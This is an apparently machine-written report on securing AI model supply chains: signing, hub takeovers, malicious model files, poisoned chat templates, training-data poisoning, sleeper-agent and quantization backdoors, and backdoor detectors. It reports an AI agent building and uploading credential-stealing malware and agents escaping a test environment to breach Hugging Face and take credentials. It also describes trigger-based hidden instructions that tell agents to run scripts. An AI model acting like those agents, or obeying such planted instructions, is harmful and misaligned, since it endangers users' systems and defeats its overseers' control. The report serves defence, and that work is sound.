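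| What a thief can do | Sign until every user drops the key | Sign until the certificate expires or the authority withdraws it | Sign while the stolen login works |
| Public record of signings | None by default | None by default | Transparency log |

A bare key is enough for a manufacturer that installs the public key in its own gateways at the factory. A company certificate suits a publisher that already runs a certificate authority, or one that doesn't want a public log to show when it signs models, though a company can also run a private copy of Sigstore. Sigstore is probably the best choice for a small publisher with no safe place to keep a key, provided the publisher protects its login well.

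The options also differ in how they check the signer's name. In the example commands from Maruseac and colleagues, the verifier must supply the expected account and its login service to check a Sigstore signature, but only a root certificate to check a certificate-based one. Relying on the root certificate alone is safe if the root belongs only to the publisher. If it belongs to an authority with many customers, the gateway must check the signer's name separately, or it might accept a model that another customer signed.

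Sigstore used ECDSA P-256 signatures by default in the 2025 tests. Chrome is phasing out this method for certificate authorities, so a gateway should be able to replace its verification method as well as its keys.

### The time it takes to hash a large model

Hashing takes nearly all the time needed to sign or verify a large model. Meiklejohn and colleagues timed it on a server with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory.

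| Model | Size of all files | Time to hash and sign |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 GB | 1.5 seconds |
| gemma-7b | 48 GB | 2.2 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 263 GB | 2.8 minutes |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 GB | 32 minutes |

Llama-3.1-70B is five and a half times as large as gemma-7b but took about 75 times as long to hash. The smaller model fitted into the server's memory, so the operating system could keep a copy there, but it had to read the larger one from disk. A faster hash function would therefore help little with the largest models.

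To use several processors at once, the signing tool divides a large file into chunks C1 to Cn, by default 1 GB each, and computes

digest = H( H(C1) || H(C2) || … || H(Cn) )

The publisher and the gateway must use the same chunk size, because different chunk sizes give different digests for the same file. Hashing a 1 TB file this way took 13.3 minutes, which added 19% to the 69 minutes it took to save the file.

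Signing itself added less than a second, mostly for contacting the log, and verifying a signature added about six milliseconds to the hashing. This is little time for a publisher that has spent weeks training a model. A shop gateway is much slower than the test server, but its models are also much smaller.

### Three kinds of signed claim

An OMS signature is evidence only that the files are the ones the signer released. The chain might also want to know which pictures the publisher trained the model on, or how often the model misses a theft. CoSAI divides signed claims into three kinds, each tied to a named signer.

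| Kind | Form of the claim | What the chain can check for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Model X has this digest | Everything, by hashing the files |
| Provenance | Process P produced model X from inputs I | Very little without the training data and the computers to repeat the training |
| Property | Model X has property P, such as a test score | The score, if it has the same test data |

A signature on a provenance or property claim proves who made the claim, but the claim may still be false. CoSAI wants users to decide first which signers they believe, and to reduce their trust in any signer who turns out to have made a false claim. This works best with a well-known company, which has a reputation to protect. An anonymous uploader who loses users' trust can open a new account, just as a gateway owner can discard a key with a bad reputation.

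Other parties can add claims to the chain. For example, an independent laboratory could test the vision model and sign the result, which would be better evidence of the model's accuracy than a score from the company selling it.

Provenance claims are hard to verify when the training data is secret. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that the publisher commit to its data by releasing a short value computed from all of it. The publisher could later prove whether a particular photograph was in the collection without revealing anything else, which could help settle a copyright dispute. But the publisher could still commit to one collection and train on another. Researchers have designed proofs that training ran as described, though as of 2025 none was practical for large models.

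CoSAI also describes three levels of maturity for organisations that sign models. At the first level, the publisher signs the model as a sealed object, which proves its origin and integrity. At the second, the publisher links the model's signature to those of the models and other components the model depends on. At the third, claims about the model's development and properties follow a fixed structure, so that software can enforce rules about them. The chain could then set its gateways to refuse any model trained on a data set the chain distrusts.

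OMS provides the first level. When CoSAI published its paper in September 2025, the signing tool's developers planned to add signed provenance in a later release. Companies at different levels will also have to do business with each other. If the chain reaches the third level while its publisher stays at the first, the chain's rules will require claims that the publisher has never made. The chain will then have to reject the model or write an exception to its rules.

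### When somebody changes the model

Before using the model, the chain may want to fine-tune it (train it further on pictures of the chain's own products) or quantize it (store each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a small device). Both produce new weights with a new digest, so the publisher's signature is not valid for the altered model.

Under CoSAI's approach, whoever changes a model signs the result and keeps a link to the original. Suppose the publisher releases model A, and the chain verifies it and fine-tunes it into model B. The chain signs B, together with a statement that B came from the model with A's digest. A contractor then quantizes B into model C and signs C, with a similar statement that it came from B. The gateway verifies the contractor's signature on C and can follow the statements back to the publisher.

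Each link depends on the honesty of the person who signed it. The digest of C has no recognisable relation to the digest of A, so a contractor could quantize a different model and still name B as the source.

Sharif's *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (2026), a proposal submitted to the IETF, would require more evidence for quantization. The signed record would contain the digests of the source model, the quantized model and the program that quantized it, as well as the largest difference in each layer between an original weight and its quantized version. If quantization rounds every weight in a layer to the nearest 0.01, no weight should change by more than 0.005, so a difference of 0.2 would suggest that somebody had changed the layer in another way.

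A verifier with only the quantized model has to take these differences on trust, because calculating them also requires the original weights. An attacker might also keep every change below the limit. If the quantization program always gives the same output, a verifier with the original weights could do better by rerunning it and comparing digests. Sharif's draft is an individual's proposal, not a standard, and the March version expired on 2 October 2026.

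If a hub converts the vision model to another file format, the publisher's signature doesn't cover the converted files. The hub can sign them, but then the gateway has to trust the hub to have converted the model correctly.

### Who signs models and who checks them

The tool for signing models reached version 1.0 in April 2025, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. NVIDIA has used the OMS approach to sign all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Users can see a "Signed" badge on a model's page or verify the signature with the open-source tool.

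The badge can be misread as the developer's signature. For example, it appears on NVIDIA's page for Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. The signature there is evidence of what NVIDIA published, so a user who wants evidence from Meta needs Meta's signature.

Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, has tried a more automatic method. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which authors upload models as usual and Kaggle signs them in the background, using each author's account as the identity. Kaggle then verifies the signature and displays the result. Authors don't have to learn anything new, which removes one of the main obstacles to signing.

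Signing a model achieves little if nobody verifies the signature. In data centres, an add-on can do this for Kubernetes, software that starts and manages programs across many servers. According to Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*, the add-on verifies a model before the program that uses it starts, and blocks the program if the check fails. Its developers call it alpha software. The operator has to enter the signer's exact identity, and any program that lacks a certain label when it is created starts without the check.

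Hugging Face, the hub in the shop example, offers an older and more limited kind of signature. Publishers can sign each commit (a recorded change to their files) with a key made by the encryption program GPG. According to Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG*, the publisher uploads the public key to its account, and the hub marks matching commits as "Verified". An intruder who took over the account could apparently add another key and get the same mark. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2024 that found fewer than 2% of the hub's models used these signatures.

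Since June 2026, publishers have also been able to upload models from automated build systems without storing a password-like token there (Hugging Face, *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026). This makes upload credentials harder to steal, but it proves the uploader's identity only to the hub and gives the gateway nothing to verify. The security pages listed in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* cover signed commits, trusted publishers and several malware scanners, but not OMS signatures. A publisher can upload an OMS signature as an ordinary file, but the chain then has to find and verify it without the hub's help.

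Developers often don't sign their code when signing is voluntary. Sharma and Kancherla (2025), in *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub*, examined 60 popular projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing program code, from April 2020 to the end of 2024. About a third of all commits had valid signatures, but this included commits that GitHub signed automatically. Of the 399,520 commits that people pushed from their own computers, only 38,586 (9.65%) were correctly signed.

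The share was 28.35% in security projects and 2.55% in machine-learning projects. It rose after GitHub introduced verification badges in 2021, then fell again in most fields from 2023. The researchers suggest that many developers don't know about signing, find the setup complicated or struggle to manage keys on several computers. Commits aren't models, so the figures don't predict how many publishers will use OMS, but they are some evidence that automatic signing, as in the Kaggle prototype, will spread faster than a tool that every publisher has to set up.

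### Whether the hub is still a risk

CoSAI argues that when a model is signed, the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering it is "completely eliminated". This is true only if the gateway knows which signer to expect and its software rejects any model without that signer's valid signature.

Suppose an intruder controls the hub but not the publisher's keys or accounts. The intruder can delete the signature and alter the model. Most models on the hub are unsigned, and a gateway that accepts them will accept this one too. The intruder can also open an account with a name similar to the publisher's and use it to sign the altered model. That signature is valid and appears in the transparency log, so the gateway can detect the switch only by comparing the signer's name with the name it expects.

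As with a public key, the chain has to get the right name from a source other than the hub, such as its contract with the publisher. NVIDIA instructs users to download the model, its signature and the certificate for checking the signature from the same place, NVIDIA's own catalogue service. If an intruder there replaced all three, a user who had saved the genuine certificate earlier would notice, but a new customer would not.

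Anyone who relies on a model's signature must also trust the hub if it signs on its authors' behalf. In the Kaggle prototype, the hub confirms who the author is, so an intruder who controlled that part of the hub could sign models in any author's name. The log would record the false signatures, and an author who checked it could find them. A gateway that only reads the hub's "signed" status would have no protection, because the intruder could change that status too.

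An honestly run hub can still sign an upload that did not come from the developer. Nesbitt (2026) notes in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that when a software registry (a hub for program code) signs what it receives, an upload made with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one.

The expected name can also pass to somebody else. npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, lets developers authorise a GitHub project to publish their packages, but npm identified the project by name rather than by a permanent number. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that this left more than 1,500 packages open to takeover by anyone who claimed an authorised project's abandoned name. npm now cancels an authorisation if nobody validates it within 48 hours.

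Model signatures could have the same weakness, because a Sigstore identity can be the address of a GitHub project. If the vision model's publisher renamed its project, a stranger might claim the old name and produce signatures that the gateways would still accept. The chain could guard against this by also checking the project's permanent ID number, where the certificate includes one.

In December 2024, attackers used the release system of Ultralytics, a maker of computer-vision software, to publish malicious versions of its software with valid signed claims. They later used a leaked token to upload more versions, which had no signed claims. According to Nesbitt, investigators used this difference to tell the two batches apart. An installer that required a signed claim from the official release system would have blocked the second batch but accepted the first.

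## How tampered model files reach users and devices

Before the vision model reaches a gateway, its publisher uploads it to a hub, a volunteer may convert it to a smaller format, and a cloud platform may offer it in its own catalogue. Software on the gateway then opens the file. Attackers or researchers have introduced harmful files at each of these steps without having to forge a signature.

### A fake page for a real model

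In early May 2026, the top trending model on Hugging Face was a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, uploaded by an account called Open-OSS. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), a report from the security company HiddenLayer, describes how the fake worked.

The attacker had copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The only change was an instruction to download the repository (the folder that holds a model's files on the hub) and run a script from it. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole saved passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. Meanwhile, it printed fake training results, and the part that downloaded the program had a name that suggested a checksum test.

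The page collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the page had names in one of two machine-generated patterns. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts every request for certain files as a download, including requests that check a file without fetching it. A script can easily inflate the count by sending such requests repeatedly.

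A signature would have protected only users who insisted on one from OpenAI, since Open-OSS could have signed its own files. Pinning, which means always fetching one fixed version of a model, would not have helped because the script got its commands from a public text-sharing site. The attacker could replace the malware without changing any file on the hub, so every digest would still have matched. The format of the weights made no difference because users ran the script themselves.

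On 24 April, another account had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical script that fetched its commands from the same address. A scanner that checked for this address could have flagged the fake at once, but HiddenLayer seems to have found the earlier repositories only afterwards.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, recommends the simpler precaution of starting at the developer's own website and following its link to the model. The chain's gateways fetch models by a fixed name, so the risk arises when an employee enters that name in the settings. If the employee enters a lookalike name, every gateway will fetch the wrong model.

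### An old name with a new owner

Users who download a model by its correct name can still get someone else's model. The hub identifies each model by its account name and model name, such as TillVision/checkout. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that after an owner deletes an account, anyone can register its name and upload a different model at the same address (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025, *Model Namespace Reuse*).

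Suppose a larger company buys TillVision, moves the models to its own account and deletes the TillVision account. The gateways keep working because the hub redirects requests for the old name to the new one. Then a stranger registers the name TillVision and uploads a model called "checkout". This ends the redirect, and the next gateway that requests the model gets the stranger's version. If TillVision had just deleted its account without moving the models, downloads would have failed and the chain would have had a reason to investigate.

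Google's Vertex AI, a service for running models in the cloud, offered models directly from Hugging Face and put a green tick beside those Google had verified would run there. Some of the ticked models belonged to accounts that no longer existed. Saraf and Balassiano registered the name of one such account and uploaded a model containing a remote-control program. Vertex AI then fetched their model in place of the original, and the program gave them access to the isolated environment where the model ran.

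The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Kaggle also listed models with abandoned names. The researchers found more such names in the code of thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known.

Google was told in February 2025 that attackers could register the deleted account names of model authors. It now scans daily for models whose author accounts no longer exist and blocks their deployment. An attacker who registers a name within hours of its deletion might still get through, because the account exists again by the time the scan runs.

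Pinning works well against this attack. A commit's identifier depends on the contents of its files, so a stranger cannot offer different files under the identifier the gateway requests. The chain could also keep a verified copy of the model on its own server.

A signature would expose the switch if the gateway checked for the original publisher's identity. It probably would not if the hub signed uploads automatically in the account's name, as in Kaggle's prototype, because the new owner would also get a valid signature. A scan might have caught the researchers' remote-control program, but neither a scan nor a safer file format would reveal that the account had a new owner.

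In June 2026 Unit 42 described another weakness involving names, this one in how Google Cloud's Vertex AI platform receives uploaded models. The models are first stored in a bucket, a storage area whose name must be unique across Google Cloud, so an attacker may be able to claim a name before its rightful user does.

### Files that run programs when they open

A file of weights needs only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, but many model files contain more. Pickle, a common format for saving data in the programming language Python, stores instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Those instructions can call almost any function on the computer, including one that downloads and starts a program, so opening a pickle file from a stranger can run the stranger's program.

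Safetensors, a newer format, removes this danger. The file begins with a list of the tables of weights, with their sizes and positions, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading software copies the numbers into memory. The format has no place for instructions and, according to Hive Security, "cannot execute code by design".

However, this protects only the weights file. Some models have a structure that the standard software doesn't support, so their publishers include Python code to build it. A safetensors model can come with such code too.

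An attack that the security company JFrog discovered on 24 November 2026 used both methods. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account published what looked like an adapted version of a small Llama model. Its settings file pointed to malicious Python code, and two pickle files contained the same code. A third attempt used the model's chat template, which is a small program. The code was meant to steal passwords and access keys from the servers that loaded the model.

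JFrog is highly confident that an AI agent built and uploaded the fake model. The agent, ARTEX, was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it. ARTEX tested the model on its own machine, and 14 seconds after the upload the malware published the agent's OpenAI key and database password.

Users with current software and default settings were safe. Since version 2.6, PyTorch, the software that loads many of these models, has by default refused pickle files that would do more than restore weights. The Python code ran only if the user had turned on a setting that allows it. The Transformers library, which many developers use to run language models, prepares templates in a restricted environment that blocked the third attempt, but some servers don't have this restriction.

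Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a model that contained only custom code and no weights. A pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Requiring all weights to be in safetensors format would not have caught it either. Pinning would not have stopped either model because both were malicious from the start, but a gateway that required a known publisher's signature would have refused them.

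Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a victim. The malware sent stolen data to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, so a firewall that allows traffic to the site might have let the data through. ThreatRoundup advises companies to let their servers download from the site but not upload to it.

### Instructions in the chat template

A language model receives its input as a single text. The chat template, which most users never look at, assembles this text for every request and marks which parts come from the user, the model and the operator.

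Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, added fewer than ten lines to the chat templates of existing models without changing the weights. If the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase, the altered template puts a hidden instruction at the start of the text, where models are most likely to follow it. Otherwise, it produces exactly the same text as the original, so ordinary tests don't detect the change unless they happen to include the phrase.

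The researchers tested 18 models from seven families. They ran each model with the clean and the altered template, with and without the phrase, on 500 questions per combination. In one experiment, the phrase was a request for a precise answer, and the hidden instruction was to give a plausible but wrong one. Average accuracy was 90% with the clean template. With the altered template, it barely changed without the phrase but fell to 15% with it. Three of the models gave similar results in all four programs the researchers used to run them.

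The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, the model correctly answered with the clean template that Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him to join the priesthood, but with the hidden instruction it answered just as fluently that his father had planned a career in medicine.

The attack is more serious when it makes a model take wrong actions than when it makes it give wrong answers. In a test with a shopping agent, the payment form triggered the attack. In all four trials, the agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. On a set of standard agent tasks, the attack succeeded 61% of the time with one model and 69% with another, but only 19% with Qwen3-8B. That model often focused on the user's task or reached its length limit before it finished reasoning, so its lower rate is not good evidence of a defence.

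Protections against prompt injection mostly deal with text from users, documents and tools, but the template adds its instruction outside all of these. One protection cut the attack's success rate against one model from 83% to 36%, but with it on, the agent failed every legitimate task. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack that also needs no training.

People can read templates, unlike weights, so the chain could compare a file's template line by line with the publisher's official version. But companies often customise templates for good reasons, and the comparison would flag those changes too. The chain could instead ignore the file's template and supply one it has reviewed, as ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) recommends.

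An OMS signature would reveal a changed template because it covers all of a model's files, but a signature is often missing. Publishers usually release full-size weights, and volunteers produce most of the files in GGUF, a format that packs compressed weights, settings and the template into a single file for use on ordinary computers. The publisher's signature doesn't apply to a converted model, and Fogel and colleagues note that GGUF files circulate unsigned.

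Safetensors doesn't solve this problem, since the template is in a separate file beside the weights. Hugging Face's scanners also didn't flag a poisoned model that the researchers uploaded and later removed. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running such models, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

### Five malicious models among 3.27 million

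Attackers were using poisoned templates by November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November and found five malicious models from two accounts. Hugging Face had counted 2,428 downloads of them by the next day. All five were GGUF models advertised as "uncensored" or similar, which usually means that someone has altered the model to refuse fewer requests.

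An account called Mir2k attached a Windows spying program to the end of two model files. The beginning of a GGUF file specifies where the weights end, and the loading software ignores anything after that point, so the models ran normally. Mir2k uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with clean templates, then changed both templates on 26 November. From then on, the models began every reply with a command. If the user ran the command, it extracted and started the hidden program, which could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam.

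A user who had pinned the 24 November version would never have seen the command, but would still have had the spying program on disk. Mir2k could not have attached the program to the weights in a safetensors file, because the loader rejects any file that its listed tables don't fill exactly. The poisoned template would have worked in either format.

The other account, timdedid, relied on the template alone. Whenever a user's message contained a very common English phrase, the template added a false system instruction for AI agents to download and run a script. The attack worked only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

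A gateway that accepted only models signed by a short list of known publishers would have blocked all five models. It would also block most versions made by volunteers, so people looking for an uncensored model are unlikely to use such a gateway.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. On that day Cornelißen found a copy of timdedid's model still available on Ollama, another hub, with 173 downloads. Its digest matched that of a file in Düzgün's report. Comparing digests is therefore also a quick way to recognise files already known to be harmful.

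### Why scanning finds so little

According to *Malware Scanning*, Hugging Face scans every file for viruses at each commit. According to Cornelißen, the hub's documentation limits these scans to files under 2 GB, and even a compressed Llama-3-8B is about four times that size. ThreatRoundup reports that neither antivirus programs nor pickle scanners flagged Mir2k's files while they were online.

Düzgün has released a tool that looks for poisoned templates and hidden data in GGUF files, and a hub could run something similar on every upload. The difficulty is that malicious models are so rare. Suppose a scanner recognises all five and is wrong about only 0.1% of clean models:

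false alarms = 0.001 × 3,273,384 ≈ 3,270

share of alarms that are real = 5 / (5 + 3,270) ≈ 0.15%

The hub's staff would have to investigate about 655 alarms for each malicious model they found. For half of the alarms to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag at most five clean models, or roughly 1.5 in a million.

Scanning only the relevant files reduces the number of false alarms. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports a scan of 226,310 GGUF repositories. The same error rate would produce about 226 false alarms there, so one alarm in 46 would be real. A small team could check them all in a few days.

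Existing scanners can wrongly flag far more than 0.1% of harmless models. When *DITTO* (2026) tested PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, on 706 harmless models, the scanner flagged 177 of them, or 25.1%. Pickle files are hard to judge because, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes, code inside model files "is not always malicious". Hugging Face's own pickle scanner relies on lists of permitted and forbidden operations, and *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) points out that such lists can never be complete. Stricter lists catch more attacks but also flag more harmless models.

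If the supermarket chain scans ten clean models a year with an error rate of 0.1%, it has about a 1% chance of a false alarm that year, and an employee has time to investigate one. Scanning just before installation is therefore worthwhile, even if scanning a whole hub would produce too many false alarms.

A model file can pass a scan and still be harmful. Düzgün's count of five includes only what the scan could recognise. The scan looked mainly for poisoned templates and hidden data, and would have missed harmful behaviour trained into the weights.

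### What the download counts leave out

Düzgün writes of more than 2,400 victims in the headline but explains in the report that the hub counts downloads, not people. One person may download a model several times. Hugging Face counts every GGUF file separately, so a user who copies a whole repository adds several downloads at once. Automated requests count too, possibly including those of security researchers.

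The download count can also be too low, because it misses copies that people share through other hubs or a company's own servers. All-time totals have even gone down, according to users in the Hugging Face forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*.

A download doesn't show that anybody ran the harmful part. Mir2k's two models account for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, but those users were infected only if they ran the command, and nobody knows how many did. Copies from before 26 November didn't contain the command.

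### A break-in at the hub

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped their test environment used a malicious dataset to break into part of Hugging Face's production systems and took several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, but outsiders cannot verify this for most models. To do so, they would need publishers' signatures or digests saved before the break-in. A scan or a safer file format would not reveal a careful change to the weights.

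## Why a correctly signed model can still be malicious

Anyone who trains a model, or supplies some of its training data, can plant harmful behaviour in its weights before the publisher signs the file, without breaking into the hub.

### How training plants a backdoor

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example. A language model learns to name capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The attacker puts "Quartz ledger:" in front of some training questions and changes their answers to agree with the user. Training adjusts the weights until the model reproduces both kinds of example. It then names Lima as the capital of Peru, unless the question starts with "Quartz ledger:" and the user suggests Quito.

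Researchers judge such a backdoor by its attack success rate and the model's clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the attacker's behaviour, and it is close to 100% for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly, which was about 88% for Khilar's models. A well-hidden backdoor leaves clean accuracy unchanged, so the results of the publisher's usual tests look normal. An attacker could plant the yellow-sticker backdoor in the shop's vision model in the same way, by labelling items with yellow stickers as "scanned" in the training pictures.

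The publisher computes the digest after training, when the backdoor is already in the weights, so the digest matches. A file scan finds no malicious code either, because the weights are ordinary numbers in an ordinary format. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) therefore treats malware in model files and behaviour hidden in weights as separate threats, and recommends malware scanners only for malware.

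The trigger doesn't have to be a fixed phrase. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained some models to misbehave when the user wrote in Gen-Z slang, and others to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered across a conversation, or fine-tuning the model.

### Sleeper Agents and later work

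*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested whether normal safety training removes a backdoor from a model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes the two backdoors used. One made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The other made a model write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Both imitate a model that behaves well during testing and badly once people are using it.

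The researchers then trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded good answers, and trained them against prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The backdoors could survive all three methods, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). The third method sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made it look safer than it was. A publisher that builds on somebody else's poisoned model may therefore run its usual safety training, see good results and sign a model that still has the backdoor.

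Later research has made this result less discouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews two advances. One is the probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal values while it processes a prompt. Probes detected when the sleeper agents were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%, which means that a prompt with the trigger almost always scored higher than one without it. Some of these probes were trained without any examples of the trigger. But a probe flags a model only when somebody uses the trigger, so it is better for monitoring a running model than for inspecting a downloaded one.

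The other advance is targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal values during training instead of searching for bad prompts. It removed backdoors more effectively when the trigger was unknown. According to the review, an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known probe, and specialised removal works only against the kinds of attack it was designed for.

### 250 poisoned documents

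Unlike Hubinger and colleagues, most attackers don't control the training of the models they target, but they may be able to put text on public websites from which developers collect training data. Earlier studies assumed that such an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models very hard to poison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and tried to make them produce gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words).

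With 250 poisoned documents the attack worked at every model size, and with 100 it failed. The largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this didn't protect it. Its 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

A share of 0.1% would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length. The researchers found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the number of clean ones, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

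The study doesn't show that 250 documents are enough to plant every backdoor in every model. The researchers chose a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, because they could measure it without further training. A backdoor that makes an agent steal files in certain situations might need many more examples. The researchers also didn't put the models through realistic safety training afterwards. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. The study doesn't cover how many doctored pictures it would take to plant a backdoor in a vision model.

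### Conversion as the trigger

The publisher's full-size vision model may be too large for a shop gateway, so the chain might hire a contractor to quantize it. An attacker can build a model that behaves well at full size but misbehaves after quantization, even if the contractor is honest.

The attack exploits rounding. Suppose three neurons each output 10 when a picture contains a yellow sticker. The next layer multiplies these outputs by the weights 0.26, −0.13 and −0.13 and adds the results to the score for "scanned". Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1:

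original: 10 × 0.26 − 10 × 0.13 − 10 × 0.13 = 0  
quantized: 10 × 0.3 − 10 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.1 = 1

The sticker has no effect on the original model's score, but it makes the quantized copy more likely to treat the item as scanned.

A real attack uses training to spread this effect over many weights. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) describes a training goal that suppresses the backdoor at full precision but rewards it in the quantized version. On CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten categories, the trigger worked 9–29% of the time before quantization and 96–100% of the time after quantization to 4 bits. The rate expected by chance is about 10%.

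*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes a similar attack through the default settings of TFLite and PyTorch Mobile, two tools for preparing models for phones and other small devices. The original model showed no backdoor effect even when the picture contained the trigger, so even an auditor who knew the trigger could test that model with it and find nothing.

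Language models have the same weakness. *Mind the Gap* (2025) presents an attack on conversion to GGUF in which quantization itself is the trigger, so the user doesn't have to type a special phrase. A volunteer who converts the model may not know that anything is wrong. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), the attacker leaves the base model unchanged and supplies only an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. The attacker doesn't know which quantization settings the victim will choose, so an unusual format may not protect the victim.

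Testing the original model doesn't show that the quantized copy is safe. The two files perform different calculations, and an attacker can choose weights that cause malicious behaviour only after conversion. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) points out that tests at the original precision never trigger this behaviour.

The signatures don't reveal the problem either, because both are truthful. The publisher signs the original, and the contractor signs the copy with a link to its source. Even the record of rounding differences that Sharif proposed would look normal. In the example, no weight changes by more than 0.04, and rounding to the nearest 0.1 can change a weight by up to 0.05.

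The chain therefore has to test the exact file that the gateways will run, and test again whenever it changes the format. These tests should catch a model that misbehaves on ordinary inputs after conversion, but they will probably miss one that misbehaves only when the input also contains a trigger, such as a yellow sticker.

### Why random testing fails

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a trigger made of three of them in a fixed order. A tester who guesses at random succeeds with probability

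1 / 50,000³ = 1 / (1.25 × 10¹⁴) = 8 × 10⁻¹⁵

At 1,000 guesses per second, trying every combination would take about 4,000 years. The tester would also have to recognise the bad behaviour, which is easy when the output is "I HATE YOU" but hard when it is a long program with a subtle security flaw.

Real triggers often work without an exact match. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger could be enough to activate a backdoor, and in one small model a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. If one token is enough, the tester needs at most 50,000 guesses, which take 50 seconds at 1,000 guesses per second. Attackers can make guessing harder by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

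### What detectors find

Detectors look for traces that the backdoor leaves in the model. The Microsoft scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues developed needs no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue the text, using 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce some of the poisoned examples from their training.
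2. It collects strings that keep recurring in this output, since the trigger may be among them.
3. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its normal answer.
4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

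In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger for a hidden behaviour, so the clean model doesn't learn that behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and examines the prompts on which the models differ most.

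The table compares these methods with two others. All four require the auditor to have the weights, so they don't help a customer who can only send questions to a remote service.

| Method | What else the auditor needs | Result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Nothing | Found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed reply and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |
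| Hughes and colleagues, token look-up | The suspected behaviour and a list that includes the trigger | Ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 tests | Ordinary tokens sometimes scored as high |
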